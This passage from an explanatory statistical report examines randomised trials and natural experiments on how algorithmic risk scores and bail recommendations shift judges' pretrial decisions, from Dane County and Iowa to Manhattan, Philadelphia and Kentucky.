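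Smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.05 ≈ 5.7 points

For the 400 women, the standard error is 4.4 points, so the same calculation gives about 12 points. This table shows the power for several true shifts.

| True shift | Power, all 1,891 cases | Power, 400 women |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% | 7% |
| 4 points | 50% | 15% |
| 6 points | 84% | 28% |
| 8 points | 97% | 45% |
| 12 points | over 99% | 79% |

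If the printout really raised agreement by 6 points in women's cases, the trial had a little better than a one in four chance of finding a significant effect. Its failure to find one is therefore very weak evidence that the printout had no effect on decisions about women.

The estimated shift of 5.6 points is statistically significant because it exceeds the threshold of about 4.0 points. The smallest detectable shift, 5.7 points, is a planning figure for how large a true shift researchers would need to expect before they could count on finding it. The estimate is close to this figure by coincidence, which doesn't mean that the trial narrowly missed significance.

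Low power also makes significant results tend to overstate the true effect. If the true shift were 3 points, the trial would produce a significant result about 31 percent of the time. Every significant rise in agreement would be at least 4.0 points, a third too high, and the average significant rise would be about 5.3 points, close to the Dane County estimate. A reader who hears about a trial only when its result is significant should expect the true effect to be somewhat smaller than the published one. This is less of a worry here than in many fields, because the researchers would probably have reported the agreement rates whatever they were.

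### Choosing a shift that would matter

The tests so far ask whether the true shift is zero. A county deciding whether to pay for the PSA has more use for a different question, which is whether the shift is large enough to justify the cost. To test this, a researcher chooses the smallest shift that would matter, m, and measures how far the estimate lies above it:

z = (5.6 − m) / 2.05

The p-value is now one-sided, because only estimates above m count as evidence that the shift exceeds it.

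| Smallest shift that matters | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 2 points | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 points | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 5 points | 0.3 | 0.38 |

At the usual 5 percent level, the first-year data show that the shift is larger than about 2.3 points. For someone who cares only about shifts above 3 points, the result is inconclusive. The estimate is well above 3, but the trial was too small to rule out a true shift below 3.

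The threshold depends on what the PSA costs and how much people value an extra match, so it can't be set by statistics alone. If the county had printed every sheet, each percentage point of shift would have meant about 19 more matches among the year's 1,891 first hearings, so a threshold of 3 points amounts to 57 a year. The county employed two full-time assessors to produce the scores. Some officials would think 57 changed orders a year worth two salaries, while others would first want to know whether the changed orders were better.

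Whoever chooses the threshold should do it before seeing the results. Otherwise a supporter of the PSA could settle on 2 points and an opponent on 3, and each could claim the trial had proved them right. Greiner and colleagues didn't set a threshold in their interim report. They called the change in the commissioner's decisions "statistically significant but mild" and wrote that they couldn't yet tell whether it mattered for policy.

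The same method can also test whether the true shift is smaller than a given size. A public defender who fears that judges will defer to an algorithm might consider a shift of 10 points alarming. The true shift is probably smaller than that, since a true shift of 10 points or more would produce an estimate of 5.6 points or lower less than 2 percent of the time.

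## Other randomised trials in Manhattan, Philadelphia and Iowa

The Dane County trial tested how one commissioner responded to one tool, so results from other courts would be useful. Imai and colleagues call it the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, but they also cite two earlier experiments with bail guidelines, the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s and a Philadelphia experiment of the early 1980s. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the Dane County trial, started two more trials of the PSA in Iowa in 2018.

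Whether Dane County's experiment came first depends on what counts as an algorithm. In both older experiments, staff gave each defendant points and used the total to decide what to tell the judge. Philadelphia's points came from a study of which defendants had missed court or been rearrested, and the PSA's weights also come from past cases, so the main difference is that people added up the points in Philadelphia.

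### Manhattan: every recommendation was for release

The private Vera Foundation (now the Vera Institute of Justice) began the Manhattan Bail Project in 1961. Many people were in New York's jails only because they couldn't afford even a low bail. Vera wanted judges to release more of them "on recognizance", which means on a promise to return to court, without depositing money. This is much like a signature bond in Dane County.

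Vera's staff checked each defendant's ties to the community and used a point system to decide who was a good enough risk. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Bail on a Scientific Footing*, Vera tried various weightings of factors including work history, family structure, criminal record and military service. Of these four, the PSA uses only criminal record.

For the controlled part of the project, Vera gave the court its recommendation for some of the eligible defendants and withheld it for others. Every eligible defendant had qualified for the same recommendation, release, so the judge agreed with Vera whenever he released someone and disagreed whenever he didn't. The agreement rate is therefore just the release rate. In the earlier formula for the agreement shift, the share of cash bail recommendations, p, is zero, which leaves:

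Agreement shift = −Δ₀ = release rate in shown group − release rate in withheld group

If judges released 30 of every 100 eligible defendants without the recommendation and 50 of every 100 with it (invented figures), the shift would be 20 percentage points.

Because every recommendation in Manhattan was for release, agreement equals the release rate, which makes the shift easy to calculate but harder to interpret. In Dane County, the printout made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others, which is good evidence that he was responding to what it recommended. In Manhattan, a judge who became more lenient whenever Vera took an interest in a case, whatever its staff had found, would produce the same result as a judge who trusted their assessment. Cohen's kappa doesn't help, because the agreement expected by chance also equals the release rate, so kappa is zero in both groups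 however large the shift.

Vera Institute of Justice's *Further Work in Criminal Justice Reform* (1977) reports that, in the controlled study, the project raised the rate at which judges released defendants on recognizance and lowered the rate at which defendants missed later court dates. Agreement therefore rose, but the report's chapter on pretrial services gives only the direction of the two changes, and a comparison with Dane County in percentage points would need the rates. That comparison should use the 3.4-point rise in agreement among Dane County defendants recommended for a signature bond, rather than the 5.6-point rise for everyone.

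The people who ran the project also reported on it. Herbert Sturz, Vera's director when the 1977 report came out, co-wrote the project's 1963 interim report with Charles Ares and Anne Rankin. But Friedman (1976), who was quite critical of what came later, accepted that the controlled experiment had shown an initial success.

A more widely repeated result is the low rate of missed trials among people released on Vera's recommendation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, courts released more than 3,500 such people over three years, and only about 60 missed trial for reasons within their control, or under 2 percent (own arithmetic). But both Vera and a judge had picked these people as good risks, so the figure doesn't show how the people the judges turned down would have behaved.

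The early success faded after the city took over the project. Friedman found that New York's Office of Probation gave low priority to verifying what defendants said about themselves, and that judges increasingly disregarded its recommendations. The Vera Institute of Justice reports that in 1971 the staff completed fewer than 80 percent of the interviews due before defendants first saw a judge.

But the same report describes judges in 1973 as comfortable with release on recognizance and routinely granting it to many people. Agreement may therefore have stayed high while the recommendations lost much of their influence. If someone had repeated the experiment in 1973, judges might have released most eligible defendants with or without a recommendation. The recommendations would then have increased agreement only slightly, partly because the original project had changed what judges considered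 normal.

### Philadelphia: a grid of charges and risks

The Philadelphia experiment tested a fuller set of guidelines, which covered cash bail as well as release. The criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson developed the guidelines with a committee of judges from the city's Municipal Court, after studying 4,800 bail decisions. The National Institute of Justice published their report on the experiment, *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, in 1984.

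The guidelines were a grid with 15 rows for the seriousness of the charge and five columns for risk. Staff from the pretrial services agency looked up the charge, added up the defendant's risk points, and found the matching cell, which contained a suggested decision. The grid suggested release on recognizance for the least serious charges in every risk group. For the most serious charges, it suggested cash bail of $2,000 to $7,500 in the lowest risk group and $3,000 to $10,000 in the highest. Some cells in between allowed anything from release on recognizance to modest cash bail.

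The committee based these ranges on what Philadelphia judges had ordered for similar defendants in the past, then adjusted them for how often those defendants had missed court, been rearrested or stayed in jail. Judges who had never seen the grid would therefore often have made decisions within its ranges.

Judges could depart from the guidelines, but were asked to give a reason on the worksheet. It listed several they could tick, including the defendant's demeanour in court, a threat to a witness, and a high probability that the prosecution would drop the case. Departing from the guidelines therefore took slightly more effort than following them.

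#### Sixteen judges

Goldkamp and Gottfredson assigned judges instead of cases because they worried that a judge who used the guidelines in some cases would remember them in the others. They drew 16 of the court's 22 judges at random, eight to use the guidelines and eight to set bail as usual. From January 1981 to March 1982, they collected 120 cases for each judge, 20 in each of six charge categories, or 1,920 in total.

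Staff prepared both sets of paperwork for every case, so the researchers knew what the guidelines would have suggested in the control judges' cases too. They could therefore count departures from the guidelines in both groups, as in Dane County.

In Philadelphia, the control judges still received the agency's usual summary of the defendant's background, with a recommendation on whether to grant release on recognizance. Any shift there is therefore the effect of replacing an older, simpler recommendation with a more detailed one, rather than of giving advice to judges who had none.

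With so few judges, random assignment can easily produce two groups that differ in ways that matter. Two of the eight judges who used the guidelines, Alan Silberstein and Charles Margiotti, had sat on the committee that designed them. They presumably agreed with the grid more than most of their colleagues would have, whether or not they saw the worksheet. The other guideline judges hadn't volunteered. Several thought the suggested amounts were too low, and some complained that a computer would soon be setting bail.

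The control judges also knew about the experiment. According to the National Institute of Justice report, the court's other judges debated the research freely at meetings while the trial was still running. If some of them adopted the ideas behind the grid, the measured shift would be too small.

The two groups had similar but not identical cases. The guideline judges had more cases involving an offense against a person (32.4 percent, compared with 28.0 percent for the control judges) and fewer in the two lowest rows of the grid (11.9 percent, compared with 15.7 percent, by my calculation), where the suggestion was always release on recognizance. Control judges probably matched that suggestion easily, so a plain comparison of the groups might slightly understate the effect of the guidelines. Comparing cases within the same row would avoid this problem.

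#### What the judges did

The two groups' overall use of release, cash bail and detention had "surface similarities", according to the report. As in Dane County, the groups differed more in how far their decisions departed from the guidelines.

The court's President Judge, Joseph Glancey, wrote in the foreword that the guidelines had clearly made bail more consistent and equitable. The court adopted them for all its judges in the spring of 1982. But Glancey had supported the project from the beginning, so he wasn't a neutral observer. Don Gottfredson, who praised the experiment warmly in the preface, wasn't neutral either. He had helped invent the guidelines method, and he joked that readers might suspect him of "paternalistic attitudes" towards its concepts and "half the authors".

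The consistency finding is relevant to agreement because if judges' orders for similar defendants move closer to the suggested range, more of them will fall inside it. But judges could also become more consistent without agreeing more with the guidelines, for example if eight judges all set bail $1,000 above them.

Suppose that judges' usual rates of agreement with the grid averaged about 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The variation between judges alone would give the difference between the two groups a standard error of 4 points (8 × √(1/8 + 1/8)), and chance variation between cases would raise it to about 4.5. The experiment would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 13 points, and it would usually miss one the size of Dane County's. Treating all 1,920 cases as independent would give a standard error of about 2.1 points, which would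 make a shift of 6 points wrongly appear large enough to detect.

A trial with 16 judges can still provide strong evidence if the effect is large and consistent. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 judges into two groups of eight. If every guideline judge had agreed with the grid more often than every control judge, the p-value would be about 0.0002, because only two of those divisions separate the judges this completely (one in each direction). The Philadelphia design is worse than Dane County's at measuring a small effect, but with 16 judges, nearly three quarters of the court, it is better at showing whether an effect holds for more than one person.

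### Iowa: two trials of the PSA

The Iowa trials are much closer to the Dane County trial because they used the same risk score, the PSA. Radio Iowa's *New assessment now being used to help with bond decisions in court* (2018) reported a plan to use it throughout the state, starting in Polk, Scott, Linn and Woodbury counties. The Access to Justice Lab set up randomised trials in two of those counties. Judges could ignore the recommendation, as they could in Dane County. Polk County's chief judge stressed this in an Iowa Judicial Branch news release.

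*A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes both designs. In Polk County, where the trial began in January 2018, the judge received the PSA if the jail's booking number was even. In Linn County, where the trial began that July, assignment depended on the person's identification number in the state corrections system, the kind of rule the Dane County researchers recommended for other jurisdictions.

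The Lab planned two years of randomisation in each county and then two years of follow-up. It wrote the 2018 report much earlier than it wanted to, at the request of the foundation that had paid for the PSA's development, and warned that it did not endorse the numbers. As of October 2026, no final results from either county appear to be public, and it is unclear whether either trial ran for its full two years.

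#### Two agreement rates, but no shift

The early report calls agreement "concurrence". Judges concurred with the PSA's recommendation in 58 percent of cases in Polk County and 83 percent in Linn County. The discussion gives only one overall rate for each county, so these figures can't show what difference the PSA made. The Polk County rate, for example, could combine 61 percent with the PSA and 55 percent without it, or it could be 58 percent in both groups.

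The Polk County rate is lower than Dane County's partly because the Iowa recommendations had more possible values, from release on recognizance, through several levels of supervised release, to a recommendation against release. Griffin and colleagues note that judges and the PSA in Polk County tended to disagree about the conditions of release. If, hypothetically, two thirds of the disagreements there were only about the level of supervision, counting just release or no release would raise agreement from 58 to 86 percent. In Linn County, the PSA recommended release on recognizance more often than anything else, and judges tended to grant it even more often than the PSA recommended it.

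Polk County could have provided a much more precise estimate than Dane County. It had about 9,000 cases with a PSA between mid-January and early October 2018, or roughly 7,900 after the Lab removed people who pleaded guilty at their first appearance. If these cases were split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the agreement shift would be about 1.1 points, and the trial could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points. Two years at the same pace would lower the detectable shift to about 2 points. The standard error and detectable shifts are this report's own calculations.

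The Lab's main reason for waiting doesn't apply to agreement. Many cases were still open in autumn 2018, and those that had ended were probably simpler and less serious than the rest. That matters a lot for missed hearings and new arrests, but not for the judge's first order, so researchers could have included open cases when comparing agreement between the trial's two groups.

They would first have needed to deal with people in Iowa who could pay a preset bail and leave before seeing a judge, and so didn't belong in the study. The Lab had found 54 of them, all in the group where judges received the PSA, because the counties recorded this information only for that group. Removing those 54 and leaving in a similar number from the other group would make the two groups less comparable. Fifty-four cases out of thousands could hardly have changed the result much, but uneven record-keeping can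 undermine a comparison even when the random assignment was sound.

#### Early figures on jail and new arrests

Polk County's first figures are striking but unreliable. People whose judge received the PSA spent an average of 2.2 fewer days in jail before their cases ended, but 20.5 percent of them were arrested again, compared with 17.9 percent of the other group. The shorter jail stays could have contributed to the higher rearrest rate, because people who leave jail sooner have more time to be rearrested. In Linn County, both differences went the other way, and neither was statistically significant.

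Griffin and colleagues compared four outcomes in each county without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006. The fall in jail time (p = 0.001) would still be significant, but the rise in arrests (p = 0.03) would not. A correction also would not make up for the missing cases. The Lab concluded that it had no credible evidence that the PSA had changed any of these outcomes.

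### Comparing the four places

| Trial | Unit of random assignment | What judges in the shown group received | Agreement | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, from 1961 | Eligible defendants | A recommendation for release | Higher with the recommendation | Positive |
| Philadelphia, 1981–82 | 16 judges | A grid with a suggested decision or range | Closer to the grid among guideline judges | Positive |
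| Polk County, from 2018 | Bookings | PSA scores and recommendation | 58% overall | None public |
| Linn County, from 2018 | Arrested people | PSA scores and recommendation | 83% overall | None public |
| Dane County, first year | Cases | PSA scores and recommendation | 75.5% shown, 69.9% withheld | +5.6 points |

In the older trials, judges in three courts moved towards the recommendations they received, which supports the direction of the Dane County result. These trials don't show that a shift of 5.6 points is typical. We would have good reasons to expect the shifts to differ even if every row had an exact figure.

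The most obvious difference is how often judges already did what was recommended. Without the printout, Dane County's judge ordered a signature bond for about 85 percent of the people recommended for one, so agreement could rise by at most 15 points. It rose by 3.4, which removed about 23 percent of the mismatches. In a hypothetical court that released only 20 percent of the people recommended for release, removing the same share of mismatches would raise agreement by about 18 points (own arithmetic). That shift would be five times as large, but it needn't mean that the judges were any more willing to take advice. Manhattan in 1961 was presumably more like the second court, since Vera set up its project because judges were requiring bail from so many people who could be trusted to come back.

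Judges may also have learned more from the information they received in some trials than in others. Vera gave New York's judges verified facts about a defendant's life in the community, which the court could not routinely check. Dane County's commissioner already had court records and, in almost every case, a defender's account of the defendant. In Philadelphia, the control judges had a recommendation of their own. When the new tool was withheld, judges therefore had different information in each trial, and the shift in agreement measures only what the tool added to it.

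It probably also matters who makes the recommendation. Vera openly wanted judges to release more people, and it chose which defendants to recommend. A judge who followed its advice was trusting the organisation as well as the point total, and the later decline under the Office of Probation suggests that this trust depended on the checking behind the advice. The PSA is calculated by a fixed formula and isn't produced on anyone's behalf, but the Dane County commissioner also heard the lawyers argue about it. None of these trials separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the people who gave it or argued about it.

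Finally, the trials measured agreement with different kinds of recommendation. Dane County's recommendation had only two values, so exactly one of the judge's two possible decisions matched it. In some cells of Philadelphia's grid, both release on recognizance and $1,000 cash bail fell within the guidelines. Such wide ranges raise agreement in both groups and leave less room for a shift. In those cells, seeing the grid could also lead a judge to order cash bail instead of release without changing measured agreement.

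## Which part of the printout moves judges

According to Imai and colleagues, the Dane County printout contained the PSA scores, the criminal history and age used to calculate them, and the DMF's recommendation. The 5.6-point rise in agreement is the effect of the whole printout, so the trial can't show whether agreement would have risen as much if the judge had seen only a list of past convictions, or only the words "signature bond".

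The answer matters to a county deciding what to print. If judges respond mostly to the criminal history, the county could get much the same effect without an algorithm. If they respond mostly to the recommendation, where the county sets the cut-off may matter more than how well the PSA predicts.

### Three explanations

The printout may influence judges by giving them new facts. The assessors searched national records as well as Wisconsin's, so the printout might list an out-of-state conviction that the commissioner would have missed. Even facts he could have found himself may be easier to use in a tidy list during a short hearing.

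Another explanation is that the judge learns about risk from the score. A judge may know that a man has a pending charge and missed a hearing last year, but not how often people with that record miss their next hearing. The score gives a rough estimate of how often they do.

The recommendation might also change the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge sets bail that keeps someone in jail who would have come back to court. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can share the blame with whoever wrote it.

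Some invented numbers illustrate her model. Suppose a judge thinks cash bail would keep a defendant in jail 60 percent of the time, and counts jailing him as a loss of 1. Releasing someone who then misbehaves is a loss of 4 for the judge, mostly from criticism. The expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for cash bail and 4 times the risk of misbehaviour for a signature bond, so the judge orders cash bail when the risk is above 15 percent. If a recommendation of a signature bond lowers the loss from a bad release from 4 to 3, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and people with risks between 15 and 20 percent now get a signature bond. A recommendation of cash bail could have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignored it would look worse if the defendant misbehaved. If the loss rose to 5, the threshold would fall to 12 percent.

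This would produce the pattern in Dane County, where the judge became stricter when the recommendation was cash bail and more lenient when it was a signature bond. New information about risk or new facts would also produce that pattern, but the explanations differ in where the changes should be largest.

| What moves the judge | Where orders should change most |
|---|---|
| Facts | Among people whose record contains something the judge would have missed |
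| The risk estimate | Among people whose score differs most from the judge's own guess, even if the recommendation stays the same |
| The recommendation | At the cut-off where the recommendation changes, even if the judge already knows the score |

### A trial with four versions of the printout

A court could separate these effects by randomly assigning each case to one of four groups. Staff would calculate the recommendation for every case, as in Dane County. The agreement rates here are invented.

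| What the judge receives | Agreement | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | |
| Criminal history | 72% | 2 points |
| Criminal history and scores | 73% | 1 point |
| Criminal history, scores and recommendation | 76% | 3 points |

In this example, the recommendation accounts for half of the 6-point shift. The lawyers would have to receive the same version as the judge. Otherwise, a prosecutor could read out the recommendation in a case where the judge was supposed to have only the history.

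To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 2 points between one row and the next, the trial would need about 7,700 cases in each group, or roughly 31,000 in total (own arithmetic). At its first-year pace, Dane County would take about 16 years to supply that many cases. A state court system could supply them much faster.

Another problem is that a judge who knows the PSA well could work out the recommendation from the criminal history. The history would then appear to have a larger effect than it does in a court where nobody knows the tool. The last row would still be informative about blame, because a recommendation the judge has worked out in his head, which nobody else in the courtroom has seen, gives him little protection from blame.

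### Kentucky kept the score and added a recommendation

Kentucky came close to the last step of this design without planning an experiment. From March 2011 to June 2013, its pretrial officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 using the same twelve questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a prior misdemeanor conviction added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of a booking, an officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. Judges could hear the risk level but not the exact score, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works.

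House Bill 463, a state law that took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. The questions and the points stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted a big change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had granted release without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have been 4 points rather than 14.

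Judges could already hear the risk level before this law, so if a recommendation affects their decisions only by informing them about risk, the law should not have changed those decisions. If a recommendation makes a bad release less damaging for the judge, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

#### The first comparison

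Albright studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases. Using a method called difference-in-differences, she compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants over the same months. The high-risk group shows what would have happened to the others without the recommendation, provided that nothing else changed for only one group.

Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half over the starting rate of 31 percent. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13 and ranged from about 10 to 20 points. It was 14.8 points for people with a score of 0, from a starting rate of 60 percent, and 10.1 points for people with a score of 13, from a starting rate of 18 percent.

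House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long and changed more than the recommendation in June 2011. It also directed police to issue citations for many misdemeanors instead of making arrests, which would have changed the mix of people reaching a judge. Albright therefore left out every offense covered by that instruction.

#### The second comparison

People with 13 points and people with 14 have nearly the same predicted risk, but after the law only those with 13 got a recommendation. Albright estimated that in this period, scoring 13 instead of 14 raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points.

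Part of that jump had other causes. Defendants with 13 points were also rated "moderate" instead of "high", and were less likely than those with 14 to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier jump from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Among people with 14 points, 16 percent were released without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

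#### Had judges already heard the risk level?

The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, where before it had been optional. If some judges were hearing it for the first time, part of the 6.2 points would be the effect of the score. Albright corrected for this in three steps:

1. She looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and only the label differs. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If everyone heard the label after the law, then judges had been using it in about 7.9/9.9, or 80 percent, of cases before.
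2. In the other 20 percent of cases, the label "moderate" was new. Its effect at the upper line can't be more than 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, because the whole jump there before the law was 6.5 points.
3. The new label therefore accounts for at most 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points, of the 6.2. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

These limits are less precise than they look, because the calculation treats each estimate as exact. The estimates from before the law are based on less than three months of data, and the 2-point difference used to calculate the 80 percent figure was not statistically significant. If judges actually used the label in only half of the earlier cases, the lower limit would be about zero under the same formulas (own arithmetic).

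Albright's other check is more convincing. She looked at people charged only with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, about 7 percent of cases. Any judge could tell that they were low risk without the label, and they had no criminal history to learn about. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. The standard error was 2.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

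### Was it blame?

The Kentucky results are good evidence that a recommendation can change judges' orders even when it gives them no new facts and little or no new information about risk, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason.

The law changed several things at once about money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who wanted to order it now had to give a reason, which took a little effort. The legislature had also made clear that it wanted fewer of these defendants to pay for their release, and some judges may have complied because they thought that was their job. Either the added effort or the legislature's wishes could explain the increase, even if no judge worried about criticism.

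Albright supports the blame explanation mainly with anecdotes. In New York City, according to a news report she cites, judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

Elections offer a better test, because they change how much criticism a judge can expect without changing anyone's record or score. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares judges' decisions before and after competitive elections. Judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards, as the blame explanation predicts. But judges who wanted to look tough before an election would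 also detain more high-risk people, whatever the algorithm recommended.

Albright's wording has varied. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, described recommendations as giving judges "reputational cover". The 2025 version refers to reduced liability, and the abstract on Albright's page at the Minneapolis Fed refers only to "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame. The estimate for people near the cut-off has also fallen from 50 percent in the 2024 version to 30 to 40 percent. In December 2025, Albright's CV listed the paper as under revision for a journal.

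### From Kentucky to Dane County

The Kentucky figure of 4.6 to 6.2 points is for people near one cut-off, while the Dane County figure of 5.6 points is for all recommendations of both kinds. Because the two figures measure different things, their similarity isn't evidence that the recommendation caused the whole Dane County shift.

Kentucky's recommendation also came from the state legislature, while Dane County's came from a local framework. A statute probably carries more authority and gives a judge more protection from criticism, so the same recommendation may have less effect on a county printout.

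Other studies suggest that recommendations influence decisions apart from any information they provide. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which officials' arithmetic mistakes sometimes made recommendations too high or too low. These mistaken recommendations still affected sentences. A mistake contains no real information about the defendant, so better facts or predictions can't easily explain the effect, although a judge who didn't notice the mistake may have thought it was informative. In bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that release rates fall sharply at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

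A change in orders may have much less effect on who is in jail. Reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). One possible reason is that some people who avoided money bail after the law would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The brief also describes "tremendous variation" between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations. The recommendation may therefore not have been the part of the printout that most influenced Commissioner Hanson, even if it is for judges on average.

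### Scores without a recommendation

In experiments with hypothetical cases, researchers can show participants an algorithm's prediction without a recommendation. Participants usually only predict what the defendant will do, and nobody blames them if they are wrong.

*Man and machine* reports that advice changed 7 percent of predictions in the bail experiment from *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). That percentage could understate the advice's influence, because people have no reason to change a prediction that already matches the advice. If participants had at first disagreed with the algorithm in 35 percent of cases (an invented figure), changing 7 percent would mean giving way in a fifth of the disagreements. That would be close to the result in Dane County, where the printout removed about 19 percent of the judge's disagreements with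 the recommendation.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid participants according to the accuracy of their predictions and showed some of them the algorithm's prediction. *Man and machine* reports that those who saw it predicted more accurately than those who didn't. But they still did worse than the algorithm, so they can't simply have copied it. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Because this experiment compared separate groups, its main results describe the quality of the predictions and can't be compared with the 7 percent.

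These results suggest that a score has some effect on people who already have the facts. It is less clear how far they apply to working judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that participants recruited online don't represent experts, and that they make predictions, whereas experts make decisions. An experienced judge may trust his own view more than a beginner would and so give the score less weight. But a judge with 30 cases to hear in an afternoon may rely on the score to save time.

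In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 laypeople make simulated government decisions, including whether to release defendants before trial. In the pretrial cases, people who saw the risk assessment responded more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived. The score seems to have changed both their predictions of risk and how much weight they gave it in their decisions.

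This makes the three explanations harder to separate. In the invented model, a judge who cares more about risk acts as if a bad release were worse than before, and a recommendation is supposed to have the same effect. A trial that added the score before the recommendation could still measure what each contributed, but it couldn't establish from the orders alone whether the score had changed the judge's beliefs or his priorities.

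Some experiments with hypothetical cases have used real judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, whose work Albright cites, found that the effect of risk assessments on judges' sentencing decisions depended on whether the defendant was relatively poor. But sentencing also has to punish, so judges may give a prediction less weight when sentencing than at a bail hearing. The most useful experiment for Dane County would give bail judges the four versions of the printout with the same invented cases. It would avoid the 16-year wait and could include enough judges to show whether they all respond to the same part of the printout.

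### The facts on the sheet

The criminal history has had the least direct testing. Research on how judges set bail without an algorithm gives some reason to think it could matter. *Man and machine* cites an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participating judges. It also cites Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges tend to release high-risk people when the current charge is minor and to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the charge is serious.

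If Dane County's commissioner had similar habits, a sheet listing someone's missed hearings and old convictions could have drawn his attention away from the current charge. His orders would then have moved closer to the recommendation even if he never looked at the score, because the PSA gives so much weight to the record.

But the same research could support the opposite conclusion, because a judge who uses only two factors may ignore most of a longer list. *Man and machine* also describes a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Such judges might skip the history and read only the last line of the printout, or they might respond to the printout only when it changed what the prosecutor asked for.

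The existing Dane County data could provide a partial test. If new facts matter most, the printout should have had its largest effect on people with convictions or missed hearings outside Wisconsin, since the commissioner's own searches covered state records. Checking this would require assessors' notes that record where each fact came from. If the recommendation matters most, the effect should change sharply between scores of 4 and 5, and only a little between 3 and 4 or between 5 and 6.

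Even the full thirty months might not be enough to answer the question. With 300 cases at each score, split evenly between the shown and withheld groups, the difference between the effects at two neighbouring scores would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points (own arithmetic). The jump at the cut-off would have to be about 22 percentage points for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

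## Whether more agreement means better decisions

When seeing the risk score moves a judge towards the recommendation, the decision improves only if the recommendation was right. To check this, researchers need to know how defendants behaved after the decision. For defendants given cash bail, they also need to know how those defendants would have behaved under a different order.

Unless a source is named, the error rates, intervals and power figures below are own arithmetic from the published counts.

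### The outcome nobody sees

Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate every decision by what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. For new criminal activity (NCA), there are four possibilities.

| | Judge orders a signature bond | Judge orders cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Would have an NCA on a signature bond** | Missed risk (error) | Correct |
| **Would have no NCA on a signature bond** | Correct | Unnecessary cash bail (error) |

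Statisticians call a missed risk a "false negative" and unnecessary cash bail a "false positive". The misclassification rate is the share of all cases that are either false negatives or false positives.

Court records can fill in the left column, because those people did get a signature bond. The right column is unknown, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done without it. This is called the "selective labels" problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers see.

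In the first-year counts that Imai and colleagues published, 110 of the 481 people given cash bail had an NCA before their cases ended. But some of the 481 spent weeks or months in jail, where they had little opportunity to commit a new offense, so many more than 110 might have had an NCA if they had all been given a signature bond.

Another shortcut is to assume that people given cash bail would have behaved like people with the same scores who got signature bonds. *Man and machine* explains that this can go wrong because a judge may set cash bail for only one of two people with identical scores, based on something in the police affidavit or the defender's account that never enters the data.

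The definition of a correct decision also considers only what would happen on a signature bond. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have had an NCA on a signature bond, even if the person paid the bail, went home and was arrested anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both cash bail and a signature bond, but measuring that requires stronger assumptions.

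### How random assignment gets around the problem

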